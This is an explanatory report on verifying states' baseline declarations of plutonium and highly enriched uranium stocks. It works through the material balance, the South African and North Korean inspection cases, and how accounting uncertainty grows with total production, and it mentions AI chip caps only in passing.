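# Baseline Declarations of Fissile Material and AI Chips: Completeness, Accumulated Uncertainty and the Case for Declaring Early

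## What a baseline declaration is and what it means to verify one

A baseline declaration is a state's statement of how much of a controlled item it holds when an agreement begins. Safeguards inspectors also call it an initial declaration. The best-studied case is fissile material, meaning plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), the two materials states use to make nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count and weigh whatever a state shows them. To find out whether it has shown them everything, they have to work out how much it should have by reconstructing how much it ever produced and how much it has since used up, lost or given away. Proposals to cap AI computing power face the same difficulty with chips.

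### Why fissile material limits the number of weapons

Plutonium and HEU are both made from natural uranium, which is almost entirely uranium-238 and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. The product counts as HEU once that share reaches 20 per cent, though weapon makers generally want about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Either route takes a large industrial operation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes obtaining such material as the hardest step towards a bomb, with design and assembly relatively simple. A state's stock of fissile material therefore limits the number of weapons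 it can build.

The ceiling is high at present. Podvig, Diakov and colleagues (2017), in *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks*, a collection of papers from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, estimate that a moderately sophisticated weapon can contain as little as 3–4 kg of plutonium or 12–15 kg of HEU. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates national stocks every year. According to its report *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. At 15 kg of HEU or 4 kg of plutonium each, that is enough for about 108,000 such weapons. This figure is crude, since many warheads contain both materials, but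 it is far higher than the 12,187 warheads that Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate existed in January 2026.

A treaty that counts only warheads leaves its parties free to build replacements from material they already own. A treaty that limits the material needs a starting figure. Suppose it obliges a state to cut its military plutonium to 10 tonnes, and inspectors watch the state dispose of 30. The state has complied if it began with 40 tonnes, but if it began with 50, it still has twice what the treaty allows. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, convened a working group on this problem in 2012. The group's 2014 report, *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, defines a baseline declaration as an initial statement of quantity against which others can compare later information and measure progress.

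The importance of the declared figure depends on the treaty. Governments have discussed a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, usually called the Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty, for decades, but have never agreed whether it should cover existing stocks. Podvig and colleagues observe that if it covered only new production, declarations of existing stocks would be a gesture of goodwill and the treaty would not need a way to check them. If it obliged states to reduce or eliminate those stocks, verification would become essential. They add that one can design an elimination scheme without an opening declaration, but that it would probably fail.

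### Correctness and completeness

Verifying a declaration requires checking both whether it is correct and whether it is complete. It is correct if the declared items exist and match the stated quantity, type and location. It is complete if it includes everything the state should have declared.

Suppose a state declares 100 containers of plutonium, with the weight, composition and location of each. Inspectors visit the stores, weigh all 100, take samples and find every container as described. The declaration is correct, but the inspectors have not learned whether there is a 101st container in a tunnel somewhere else. Their readings would be the same whether or not it existed, however accurate their scales were.

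To check a declaration for correctness, inspectors measure and sample what the state presents to them. Anatoly Diakov, a Russian physicist with a paper in the collection by Podvig and colleagues, calls this relatively straightforward, at least in concept. Inspectors need the declaration to list identifiable batches at named places because otherwise, as NTI points out, a state could present the same batch at several sites. The practical obstacle in a nuclear-armed state is access, since no government is likely to let foreigners measure the contents of its deployed warheads.

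Completeness is harder to verify, even with full access to every declared site. A serious search of the country for undeclared material would require short-notice inspections in military installations of every kind, and 4 kg of plutonium metal takes up only about as much room as an orange. Malte Göttsche, a physicist who works on nuclear verification, finds such a search very hard to imagine. He describes the alternative in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (2024). Inspectors can study the history of production and removals, calculate the stock that should exist today, and compare it with the declared stock.

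### The material balance

Diakov writes the calculation as a formula:

Z = P − (T + W + NW)

Z is the current stock and P is all the material the state has ever produced. T is the material it used in weapon tests, W is the material it lost to waste, and NW is the material it used for non-weapon purposes, such as fuel for naval reactors.

For example, a state that has produced 100 tonnes, exploded 3 in tests, lost 7 to waste and put 20 into submarine fuel has 70 tonnes left. If the treaty requires it to declare only Z, its current stock, it can easily hide 5 tonnes by declaring 65. The inspectors will weigh the 65 tonnes and have no other figure to compare with the result. An honest state with the same uses and losses would also have 65 tonnes if it had produced 95.

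If the state must declare all the terms, it has more lying to do.

| Tonnes | Honest declaration | Stock understated | Stock understated, waste overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production (P) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tests (T) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waste (W) | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Non-weapon uses (NW) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Stock according to the formula | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| Stock the state declares (Z) | 70 | 65 | 65 |
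| Gap | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If the state understates only its stock, the declaration has a gap of 5 tonnes. To close the gap, the state must falsify another entry, either by inventing 5 tonnes of waste or by denying 5 tonnes of production. A balanced declaration therefore doesn't prove that the state is honest, and Göttsche warns that a state could hide weapon material by exaggerating its losses. But the second false entry concerns a particular reactor or waste tank, where inspectors may be able to find evidence.

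For Diakov, then, a declaration of Z becomes verifiable only if the state declares several other things beside it:

- its total production, site by site, with the methods it used and the history of each plant;
- the quantities that went into tests, into waste and into non-weapon uses;
- the errors that it attaches to all these estimates.

A full account also includes two things the formula leaves out: material the state imported or exported, and small losses through radioactive decay and nuclear reactions. Inspectors would also want the operating records behind the totals. For a plutonium reactor, these cover the fuel design, the flow and temperature of the cooling water, and the burn-up of the fuel (how much energy it produced before operators removed it). For an enrichment plant, they cover how operators arranged the machines, how much uranium went in, and how much came out as product and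 as "tails", the depleted remainder.

The state would also have to divide its current stock by use. NTI's sample form has separate columns for material in warheads, stocks available for warheads, naval programmes, other military uses, material declared excess to military needs, and civil programmes. It distinguishes weapon-grade material from the rest, and fresh material from material that has been through a reactor.

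The column for warheads causes the most trouble because the amount of material in a weapon is a design secret. Leaving it blank would defeat the purpose, because a state could then declare its warheads by number and its other material by mass, and leave a large quantity unaccounted for. NTI's group offered two ways to avoid this. The state could declare the total mass that went into its weapons complex without revealing how much is in warheads and how much is in storage. Or it could declare one aggregate figure for all its warheads. An outsider could try to calculate an average per weapon from that figure, which would reveal little about the large, mixed arsenals of the United States and Russia but more about a small arsenal with few designs.

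### Gaps in honest books

Real accounts seldom balance, even when nobody is cheating. The inventory difference, or "material unaccounted for", is the gap between the stock implied by the records and the measured stock. In its latest plutonium account, which NTI reprints, the United States listed 111.7 tonnes of production and receipts through 2009 and 14.0 tonnes of removals, including 7.8 tonnes of waste and 3.4 tonnes used in tests and wartime. After a small adjustment for rounding and classified transactions, the records implied a stock of 97.8 tonnes. The measured stock was 95.4 tonnes, so the inventory difference was 2.4 tonnes.

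An audit can also find more material than the records show. When the United Kingdom audited its military HEU, it found 21.86 tonnes, while the records accounted for only 21.64. Theft cannot explain a surplus, so Podvig and colleagues treat inventory differences as a normal result of accounting that should be investigated but does not necessarily mean material is missing.

The importance of a gap depends on how many weapons' worth of material it represents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, measures material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for a first weapon, either 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. These figures exceed the content of a modern weapon partly because they allow for losses in manufacture. The American inventory difference comes to 300 significant quantities.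 NTI's group doubted that 8 kg was a sensible threshold for a state with thousands of warheads, because one more would make little difference, and suggested 80 to 160 kg. It expected the threshold to fall again as arsenals shrank.

### Nuclear archaeology

A material balance is only as reliable as its figure for P, which comes from the declaring state's own records. Inspectors therefore need evidence independent of those records. In 1990 the American physicist Frank von Hippel proposed looking for it in the physical remains of the production complex, an approach later called nuclear archaeology. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear archaeology*, worked out two techniques.

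The first technique applies to plutonium. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also strike the permanent parts of the reactor core and create long-lived radioactive isotopes in them. By measuring those isotopes, an inspector can estimate how many neutrons passed through each region of the core over the reactor's life, and from that how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The technique for HEU uses the tails. Natural uranium contains a trace of uranium-234, which enrichment removes along with the uranium-235 but in a different proportion. Fetter showed that an inspector can tell from the ratio of the two isotopes in a container of tails whether the plant was making low-enriched reactor fuel or HEU at the time.

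Neither measurement requires access to a weapon, so the approach is less intrusive than a search. But both techniques test only production, and the removals in the balance need testing too. Plutonium used in an underground explosion thirty years ago, for example, is very hard to measure. Podvig and colleagues judge that most removals leave no physical evidence that an outsider could examine. The term has since widened, and NTI also uses it for preserving the records, samples and buildings that a later investigation would need.

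### How completeness became an inspection task

The inspection of declarations grew out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s requires each of these states to submit an initial report on all its nuclear material. Canada, West Germany and Japan already had substantial civil programmes when they joined, but according to Podvig and colleagues, nobody envisaged formally checking that the initial reports were correct and complete. The Agency gradually became confident in them as years of routine inspection turned up nothing suspicious.

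In routine inspections, inspectors measured material, checked building layouts and installed cameras only at sites that the state had declared. Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. The decisive case was Iraq, an NPT member whose declared sites were under safeguards. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret weapons programme there. Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite the inspections, and governments responded by strengthening them considerably. In the same few years, the Agency had to judge whether South Africa and North Korea had declared all their material.

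The main legal result was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA approved in 1997. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and make it politically much easier for inspectors to visit a suspect site. According to Göttsche, the IAEA currently verifies that initial declarations are both correct and complete, but it can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if an Additional Protocol is in force there. Even then, the state is not legally required to give details of its past activities. Baker reports no known major failure of safeguards where the Protocol was in place.

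That record is encouraging, but it comes from states without nuclear weapons, and the lesson of Iraq was about hidden plants. The older nuclear powers' plants are mostly well known, but one of these states could leave some of the material they produced decades ago out of its baseline declaration. Visits to suspect sites would do little to uncover that material if inspectors didn't know which sites to suspect.

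### Who has declared

The NPT does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to declare their military stocks. Two have done so voluntarily. The United States published a history of its plutonium in 1996 and updated it in 2012. It released two accounts of its HEU in 2006 and newer HEU figures in 2016. The accounts include annual production and a breakdown by site. The United Kingdom began in 1998 with one sentence in a defence review, which gave its defence stocks as 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, 21.9 tonnes of HEU and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium. It published fuller reports on plutonium in 2000 and on HEU in 2006, though the HEU report did not give the level of enrichment.

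No other state had published a comparable account by mid-2026. In Kristensen and Korda's stock tables, the American and British military figures are based on official declarations, while those for the other nuclear-armed states are estimates by outside analysts. The closest to an exception is North Korea, which reportedly declared 37 kg of plutonium in 2008 during negotiations over its programme.

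Nine states, including all five recognised nuclear powers, agreed in 1998 to report their civilian plutonium stocks to the IAEA every year. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the total at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024. These reports do not cover the plutonium in weapons programmes, and China has filed none since its report for 2016.

The general trend is not towards openness either. The United Kingdom announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the size of its warhead stockpile, and the last treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their strategic forces expired in February 2026. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) describes unilateral disclosures as discretionary, reversible and often impossible to verify. The American and British accounts have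 the same weaknesses, since no treaty required them or gives inspectors the right to check them. They are still far better than nothing. Russia has published no account at all, and Kristensen and Korda can only estimate that it has 672 tonnes of HEU in or available for weapons, plus or minus 120 tonnes. At 15 kg a weapon, 120 tonnes would be enough for 8,000 weapons.

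## How inspectors test whether a declaration is complete

Most practical experience of testing whether a declaration is complete comes from two small programmes, South Africa's and North Korea's, which the IAEA examined in the early 1990s. The checks supported South Africa's declaration but not North Korea's. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, describes the South African case as the only practical attempt to verify how much fissile material an enrichment programme had produced outside safeguards (VERTIC, 2021).

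Inspectors work through the material balance in order. They measure the declared stock, collect the operating records, recalculate production, check the removals, and compare the stock that should exist with the stock they measured. They then investigate each discrepancy and decide whether they can explain any that remain. Honest error and concealment can both leave traces during these steps, and the two are often hard to tell apart at first.

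| Step | Honest error | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the declared stock | An old estimate of a container's contents proves too high or too low | A container holds less than the state declared, or turns up at two sites |
| Collect operating records | Pages are missing, or staff never recorded materials they thought worthless | The ink or paper is too recent, or the recorded output is suspiciously regular |
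| Recalculate production | The plant ran less well than its design implies | The log shows a stoppage while the plant was running |
| Check removals | Nobody measured the waste properly | The state reports waste, tests or dilution that never happened |
| Compare | There is a gap, in either direction | The stock is smaller than the calculation predicts, or the gap has vanished because the state falsified another entry |
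| Investigate discrepancies | The gap shrinks as inspectors examine more evidence | Explanations conflict with independent evidence, or the state refuses access |

### South Africa's stock and records

South Africa enriched uranium outside safeguards at a pilot plant near Pretoria, and by 1989 it had built six nuclear weapons. It then dismantled them and melted down the HEU. In July 1991 it joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, and in October it sent the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. The report did not mention the weapons. As the Institute for Science and International Security explains, the treaty required South Africa to account for its material but not to reveal its past weapons work.

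In September the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, had asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. The inspectors had little precedent to follow. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of dialogues from PNNL, an American government laboratory, one inspector recalls that they had a long discussion in the Director General's office about whether "correctness" already implied completeness, and decided to treat the two as separate questions.

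Measuring the stock was the easy part of the inspection. The HEU from the weapons was stored as ingots, and inspectors checked the declared amounts of uranium and uranium-235. In August 1992 they took inventories at South Africa's facilities almost simultaneously, which makes it hard for a state to present the same batch twice. The initial report needed some corrections, according to the IAEA. Staff had made mistakes, and operators later replaced some estimates with measurements, particularly for uranium they could recover only by cleaning out old equipment.

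The exact amount of HEU that South Africa declared is still secret (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019). Albright (2015) estimates in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* that the country held somewhat more than 800 kg in 1991, with an average enrichment of about 70 per cent.

Inspectors could examine South Africa's whole stock because the country had no weapons left. A state that kept its weapons, and kept their contents secret, could hide plutonium by overstating how much each one held. *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (US National Research Council, 2005) gives the example of a state that declares 500 kg of plutonium, all of it in 100 weapons. Even if inspectors are certain that the state never produced more, each weapon might contain only 4 kg, which would leave 100 kg, enough for another 25 weapons.

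The records took more effort. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that ran the plants, at first offered only the operating records of the pilot plant. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspection team considered these insufficient and obtained a good deal more:

- accounting and operating records for the pilot plant and for a larger "semi-commercial" plant, which made low-enriched fuel for power reactors;
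- the history of all flows of nuclear material, including imports;
- the AEC's own yearly figures for material unaccounted for;
- the pilot plant's electricity consumption from 1980 onwards.

The team was fortunate that these records existed. Safeguards agreements only require a state to keep its records for five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

One notable gap was that the inspectors never saw the shipping documents for uranium the AEC had imported outside safeguards, because the AEC would not name the foreign suppliers. This mattered because a plant can make more HEU from a given quantity of feed if the feed is already slightly enriched. The team therefore analysed samples from the plants, and found no evidence that the operators had used imported low-enriched uranium as feed.

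The inspectors also had to check whether the records were genuine. They gave samples of the paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, all of which dated it correctly. One inspector told PNNL that he had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognise the habits of individual operators in the entries and did not think anyone could fake that. The National Research Council suggests that inspectors also look for implausibly steady output and compare the logs with old satellite photographs, which may show activity at a plant that was supposedly idle. It warns, however, that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate.

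### Recalculating production

An enrichment plant does not create or destroy uranium, so the uranium-235 that enters must leave or remain in the equipment. In the National Research Council's example, a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7.1 kg of uranium-235. It produces 4 kg of HEU, containing 3.6 kg of uranium-235, and 996 kg of tails, containing the other 3.5 kg. An inspector who knows how much uranium-235 went in and how much is in the tails can therefore calculate how much should be in the HEU.

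This method's weakness is that a small error in the tails causes a large error in the calculated product. If the tails in the example contain 0.36 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.35, they hold an extra 0.1 kg of it, and the calculated output of HEU falls by nearly 3 per cent.

The operators of South Africa's pilot plant measured their HEU carefully but paid little attention to the depleted uranium, or tails, which had almost no financial value. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, reports that they neither weighed nor assayed the tails accurately. About 370 tonnes of tails sat in some 600 cylinders, each of which the operators had filled in layers. The share of uranium-235 in the tails had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the life of the plant.

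The AEC put the average at 0.456 per cent, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Cochran, a physicist at an American environmental organisation, worked out what this implied. Over 370,643 kg of tails, an error of 0.071 percentage points comes to 263 kg of uranium-235. Two standard errors come to 526 kg, the figure that the AEC itself had published. On Cochran's estimate, the HEU should have contained about 758 kg of uranium-235, so the range ran from roughly 230 kg to 1,280 kg. A calculation this imprecise could neither confirm South Africa's declaration nor refute it. (The abstract of Cochran's paper gives 256 kg as the uncertainty, which conflicts with the text.)

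The actual discrepancy was much smaller than 526 kg. The AEC had said publicly that the uncertainty was more than five times the discrepancy, from which Cochran inferred that the store held 88 to 105 kg less HEU than the calculation predicted. This gap could be innocent. If the average share of uranium-235 in the tails was only about 0.025 percentage points higher than the AEC had estimated, the tails contained all the missing uranium-235. But Cochran pointed out that the gap was also enough for two more weapons of the South African type, and that more accurate measurements of the tails could just as easily widen it as close it.

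The inspectors also estimated production by using the operating records and design documents to recalculate the pilot plant's output for each day of its life of about fifteen years. They did much of this work on hand calculators. The records listed feed and product, operating conditions, and which stages of the plant had been working. Technical reports described chemical losses that had reduced the plant's output and were peculiar to its gas mixture and construction materials.

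This detail mattered because the plant had not run steadily. Technical problems stopped it from making any enriched uranium between August 1979 and July 1981, and in 1986 its operators spent about six months producing low-enriched reactor fuel. An estimate that assumed steady production would have included HEU that South Africa never made. A state that wanted to hide HEU could invent such a stoppage, but would then have to explain the electricity the plant had used. South Africa's electricity data began in 1980, so they covered most of the 1979–1981 stoppage.

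According to the National Research Council, the recalculated output agreed with the declaration to within 25 kg. This is much smaller than Cochran's 526 kg, but the two figures are compatible because they measure different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 526 kg of uranium-235 | The AEC, discussed by Cochran | Two standard errors in the HEU output when calculated from the poorly measured tails |
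| 88–105 kg of uranium-235 | Inferred by Cochran from the AEC's statement | The gap between that calculated output and the HEU in store |
| Under 25 kg of HEU | National Research Council | The margin left after inspectors had examined the operating records, the plant and its staff |

The National Research Council describes 25 kg as roughly 5 per cent of the declared HEU, but on Albright's estimate of the stock it is nearer 3 per cent. The Council does not explain its figure, which may be a share of the 478 kg that, according to Albright, went to the weapons programme. Albright estimates that the seven weapon cores South Africa had made by the end of its programme contained 385 kg in total, or about 55 kg each. A hidden 25 kg would not have been enough for another weapon of that design, but it would have been enough for a more advanced one.

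The IAEA had not measured all the tails when it reached its conclusion in 1993. According to the National Research Council, it decided that a full assay would reduce the uncertainty only somewhat and would not justify the considerable expense. Inspectors did measure some samples, which confirmed that the tails contained substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts showed, as the operating records had implied. This agreement between two independent methods was strong evidence for the innocent explanation. But inspectors had only sampled the tails, and in 1994 Cochran was urging the United States to take up a South African offer to measure them more accurately.

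### Waste and other removals

South Africa had few removals to explain, since it had never used HEU in a nuclear test. Albright estimates that the pilot plant produced about 990 kg of HEU. The AEC diluted almost 170 kg of this to make fuel for power reactors, and about 10 kg was lost in making weapon parts and research-reactor fuel. That leaves about 810 kg, which matches Albright's figure for the stock in 1991. These figures show the size of the entries that inspectors had to verify, but their agreement is not an independent test.

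Inspectors verified South Africa's records of highly enriched uranium (HEU) by comparing accounts from different organisations. The HEU that the pilot plant had sent out had to match the HEU that the conversion and fuel plants had received. The Atomic Energy Corporation's (AEC) records of HEU supplied for weapons had to match those of Armscor, the state arms manufacturer. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that all the HEU supplied to Armscor had gone back to the AEC and was under safeguards from the day the agreement with the IAEA took effect. Inspectors could not make the same comparison for the natural and depleted uranium used in the weapons programme, because both organisations had regarded it as ordinary metal and had not recorded its transfer.

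Waste was harder to measure. Thousands of drums of filters, uranium deposits and discarded parts stood on a hill at the site, and the inspectors wanted to measure a random sample to estimate how much uranium the drums contained. Random sampling meant they might have to reach even the last drum in the last row, and there were cobras and pythons among the drums. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, told PNNL that they wanted only a rough estimate, enough to close the material balance.

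More careful measurements went on for years after the IAEA accepted South Africa's declaration, and Albright reports that they added a relatively small amount to the declared stock of HEU. Kelley (2023), a former inspector who took part, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that it took until 2012 to characterise some of the waste. South Africa had therefore declared slightly too little HEU, apparently by accident. A state that wanted to hide HEU would be more likely to exaggerate its waste.

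### From discrepancy to conclusion

In the first of two reports, in September 1992, the IAEA described "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances of both South African enrichment plants. It suggested that poor measurement might be the cause, but it said it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete.

One of its visits that year shows how little such a statement may imply. Acting on information it had received, the team went to an air force target range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. The team found a metal building that the air force said was a store and workshop, took environmental samples, and reported finding no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. The report was accurate, but in March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear weapons, and the IAEA learned that in 1976 and 1977 the country had dug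 two shafts at Vastrap for nuclear tests.

The revelation was not a complete surprise. Perricos recalls that South Africa had declared far more HEU than its research reactor needed. The balance of material had pointed towards a weapons programme, although the visit to the test site had not. South Africa had included the HEU in its initial report, even though it kept the weapons programme secret for another year and a half.

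After the announcement, the inspectors questioned former staff, visited weapon facilities and re-examined the enrichment records. By September 1993 they had reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy substantially, and the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. The IAEA had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the semi-commercial plant, a lower priority because that plant made only low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons without further enrichment.

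In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, attributes the match partly to the counting of previously unreported HEU from the weapons programme. The IAEA's report does not support this. It compares the plant's capacity with the figure in the initial report of 1991, and attributes the smaller discrepancy to consultations with the AEC and a closer reading of the records.

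Much of this was possible because South Africa gave the inspectors a standing invitation to visit any site connected with the former weapons programme. It considered requests for other sites case by case, and Kelley reports that it granted all of them. However, it refused to discuss its foreign suppliers or its military delivery systems. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three safeguards officials, add that the work needed extensive resources and close cooperation over disused plants and their archives. According to Kelley, reconciling the enrichment figures took hundreds of person-days, compared with about 30 for investigating the weapons themselves.

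### North Korea

In its initial report in 1992, North Korea said that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had recovered about 90 grams from damaged fuel. The plutonium came from a small reactor at Yongbyon, which had been running since 1986. Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the reprocessing waste, which still contained traces of plutonium, and swabbed surfaces in the plants.

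They then compared the isotopes. Fuel in a reactor first forms plutonium-239, and some of this absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. The longer the fuel stays in, the higher the share of plutonium-240. Reprocessing is chemical, so it does not separate plutonium isotopes. The plutonium a plant extracts from a batch of fuel should therefore have the same isotopic composition as the traces left in the waste.

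North Korea's declared plutonium contained 2.4 per cent plutonium-240, but the traces of plutonium in its waste contained about 2.25 per cent. At least some of the waste had therefore come from fuel that spent less time in the reactor than the fuel that produced the declared plutonium. North Korea had separated plutonium from some other fuel as well, so its claim to have carried out a single operation was false.

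Inspectors could not tell from the measurement how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. A trace of plutonium in a waste tank has the same isotopic composition whether the plant extracted a few grams or several kilograms, and if the tank contains waste from more than one batch, the measured isotope share is an average across the batches. Inspectors also could not tell from the isotopes where the undeclared plutonium was or whether North Korea still had it.

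The largest uncertainty concerned 1989, when the reactor was idle for 70 to 100 days and North Korea could have replaced some or all of its fuel. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, give estimates of the fuel's mass and burn-up which imply that a full core removed in 1989 would have contained about 8 kg of plutonium. North Korea could therefore have omitted anything from a trivial amount to about one significant quantity from its declaration.

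More access might have settled the matter. In 1993 the IAEA used its legal power to demand a special inspection, which Kelley says it has hardly ever done. That March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It shut down and unloaded the reactor in 1994 and agreed to freeze its programme, but nobody has established what happened in 1989.

Jung and colleagues propose using reprocessing waste to reconstruct a reactor's history. The waste contains many isotopes, in proportions that depend on how heavily the reactor irradiated each core and how long ago the fuel came out. The method starts with a range of plausible values for both quantities for each core. A computer model predicts the composition of the waste for different combinations of these values, and a statistical procedure finds the combinations that fit the samples. The study uses eight ratios between isotopes of barium, cadmium,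 europium, gadolinium and samarium, and allows for a 5 per cent error in each.

No inspector has been able to collect the necessary samples, so the researchers simulated them. They first assumed that the reactor had discharged five cores by 2018, with all the waste in one tank, and varied what the inspectors believed beforehand:

- When the inspectors began with narrow and accurate ranges, the samples were consistent with them but added little.
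- When the ranges were wide, the method found the correct burn-up for all five cores.
- When the ranges were wrong, as they would be after a false declaration, the results bunched against the lower limit. Inspectors would have seen that the declared burn-up was too high.

The method could not recover the dates when the cores were removed, but it did better at counting them. The researchers simulated one history with five cores and another with six, in which North Korea had replaced the whole core in 1989. In both cases the method favored the correct number.

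This would be valuable evidence about 1989, but it would do little to narrow the estimate of total plutonium production. The method put the total at 79 ± 2 kg with five cores and 83 ± 3 kg with six, and these ranges overlap. The study also assumes that North Korea reprocessed every core completely and mixed all the waste together, and it does not test whether only part of the core came out in 1989. A state with something to hide could also deny inspectors access to the relevant tank. Because the reactor has a graphite core, inspectors could sample the graphite as well, using the technique Fetter described, and check the two sets of results against each other.

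### What a match can establish

The South African and North Korean declarations both failed their first comparison. The uranium-235 in South Africa's books did not balance, but the discrepancy was calculated from badly measured tails and lay well within the error of those measurements. Careless bookkeeping could account for all of it. Ordinary accounting errors could not explain North Korea's discrepancy, which was in the isotopic composition of its plutonium, because weighing plutonium wrongly does not change its isotopes. The isotopes proved that the declaration was false, but they did not show how large the omission was or what North Korea had intended.

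A match proves less than a mismatch. The inspectors in South Africa had a margin of up to 25 kg, so if the government had kept back 20 kg of HEU, the figures could still have agreed and the IAEA could have published the same conclusion. How much a match proves depends on how likely the inspectors were to find an omission if there was one. In South Africa they had authenticated records, two ways of calculating production, samples of the tails, interviews with staff and almost unlimited access, so they could be fairly confident that no large quantity was missing, though they could not rule out a small one.

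The IAEA's "broader conclusion" rests on the same kind of reasoning. Each year the Agency reviews its findings for every state that has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. If it has seen no sign that the state diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities, it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Where the Protocol is not in force, its conclusion covers only the declared material.

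The broader conclusion turns two reports of finding nothing into a positive statement about everything a state possesses. How far to trust it depends on how thoroughly the Agency has searched. South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002, and according to the Belfer Center the IAEA first drew the broader conclusion there for 2010, nineteen years after the initial report. Technicians were still characterising waste that contained HEU two years later, so the conclusion was compatible with some remaining uncertainty about the exact stock. It expressed the Agency's judgement, after two decades of access, that nothing pointed to hidden material.

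A state that keeps nuclear weapons could not receive this conclusion, because part of its material is not in peaceful use. Inspectors could at most report that its declared stock was consistent with its past production, within some margin of uncertainty. The National Research Council expects this uncertainty to be a much greater problem for the five recognised nuclear powers than it was for South Africa, whose weapons programme may have been the smallest and shortest successful one.

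## Why uncertainty grows with total past production

South Africa made about 990 kg of HEU, and inspectors finished there with a margin of uncertainty of under 25 kg, or about 2.5 per cent. *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production* (Frank von Hippel, 2011) puts American production at about 850 tonnes. If inspectors matched the South African percentage in the United States, their margin would be about 21 tonnes, or 850 significant quantities.

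The percentage can change, however. As a state makes more material, some errors in its accounts partly cancel out while others accumulate, and the final margin depends mainly on those that accumulate.

### How the errors add up

A production total is the sum of many measurements. A reprocessing plant, for example, processes spent fuel in batches, and its staff measure the plutonium from each one. Suppose a state has made P tonnes of plutonium in N equal batches of P/N tonnes each.

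Some errors are independent from batch to batch. For example, a technician might take a sample that is slightly too rich on Monday and one that is slightly too weak on Tuesday. If r is the standard error of one batch as a fraction of its size, a typical batch is wrong by rP/N tonnes. Independent errors partly cancel when the batches are added, so the error in the sum of N batches is √N times the error in one batch, or rP/√N tonnes.

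Other errors are shared by every batch. A scale that reads 1 per cent high makes each batch look 1 per cent too heavy, so the total is also 1 per cent too high, however many batches there are. A standard error s common to all batches adds sP to the uncertainty of the total.

The two kinds of error have nothing to do with each other, so their squares add:

standard error = √((sP)² + (rP)²/N) = P·√(s² + r²/N)

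Suppose a state has made 100 tonnes of plutonium in 1,000 batches, with an independent error of 5 per cent per batch and a shared error of 1 per cent. The independent errors add up to about 0.16 tonnes and the shared error to 1 tonne. Combined in quadrature, they come to 1.01 tonnes, so the accounting uncertainty, which is two standard errors, is about ±2 tonnes. Nearly all of this comes from the shared error, even though the independent error is five times larger for each batch.

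The next table keeps the batches at 0.1 tonnes each and changes only the number of them.

| Production (t) | Batches | Independent error (t) | Shared error (t) | Accounting uncertainty (t) | As a share of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.01 | ±0.04 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 | ±0.22 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 1 | ±2.0 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10 | ±20 | 2.0% |

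Each tenfold increase in production multiplies the shared error by ten but the independent error by only about three, because the independent error grows with the square root of production. With these values, the two errors are equal at 25 batches, or 2.5 tonnes. Beyond that, the shared error dominates and the total uncertainty becomes nearly proportional to production.

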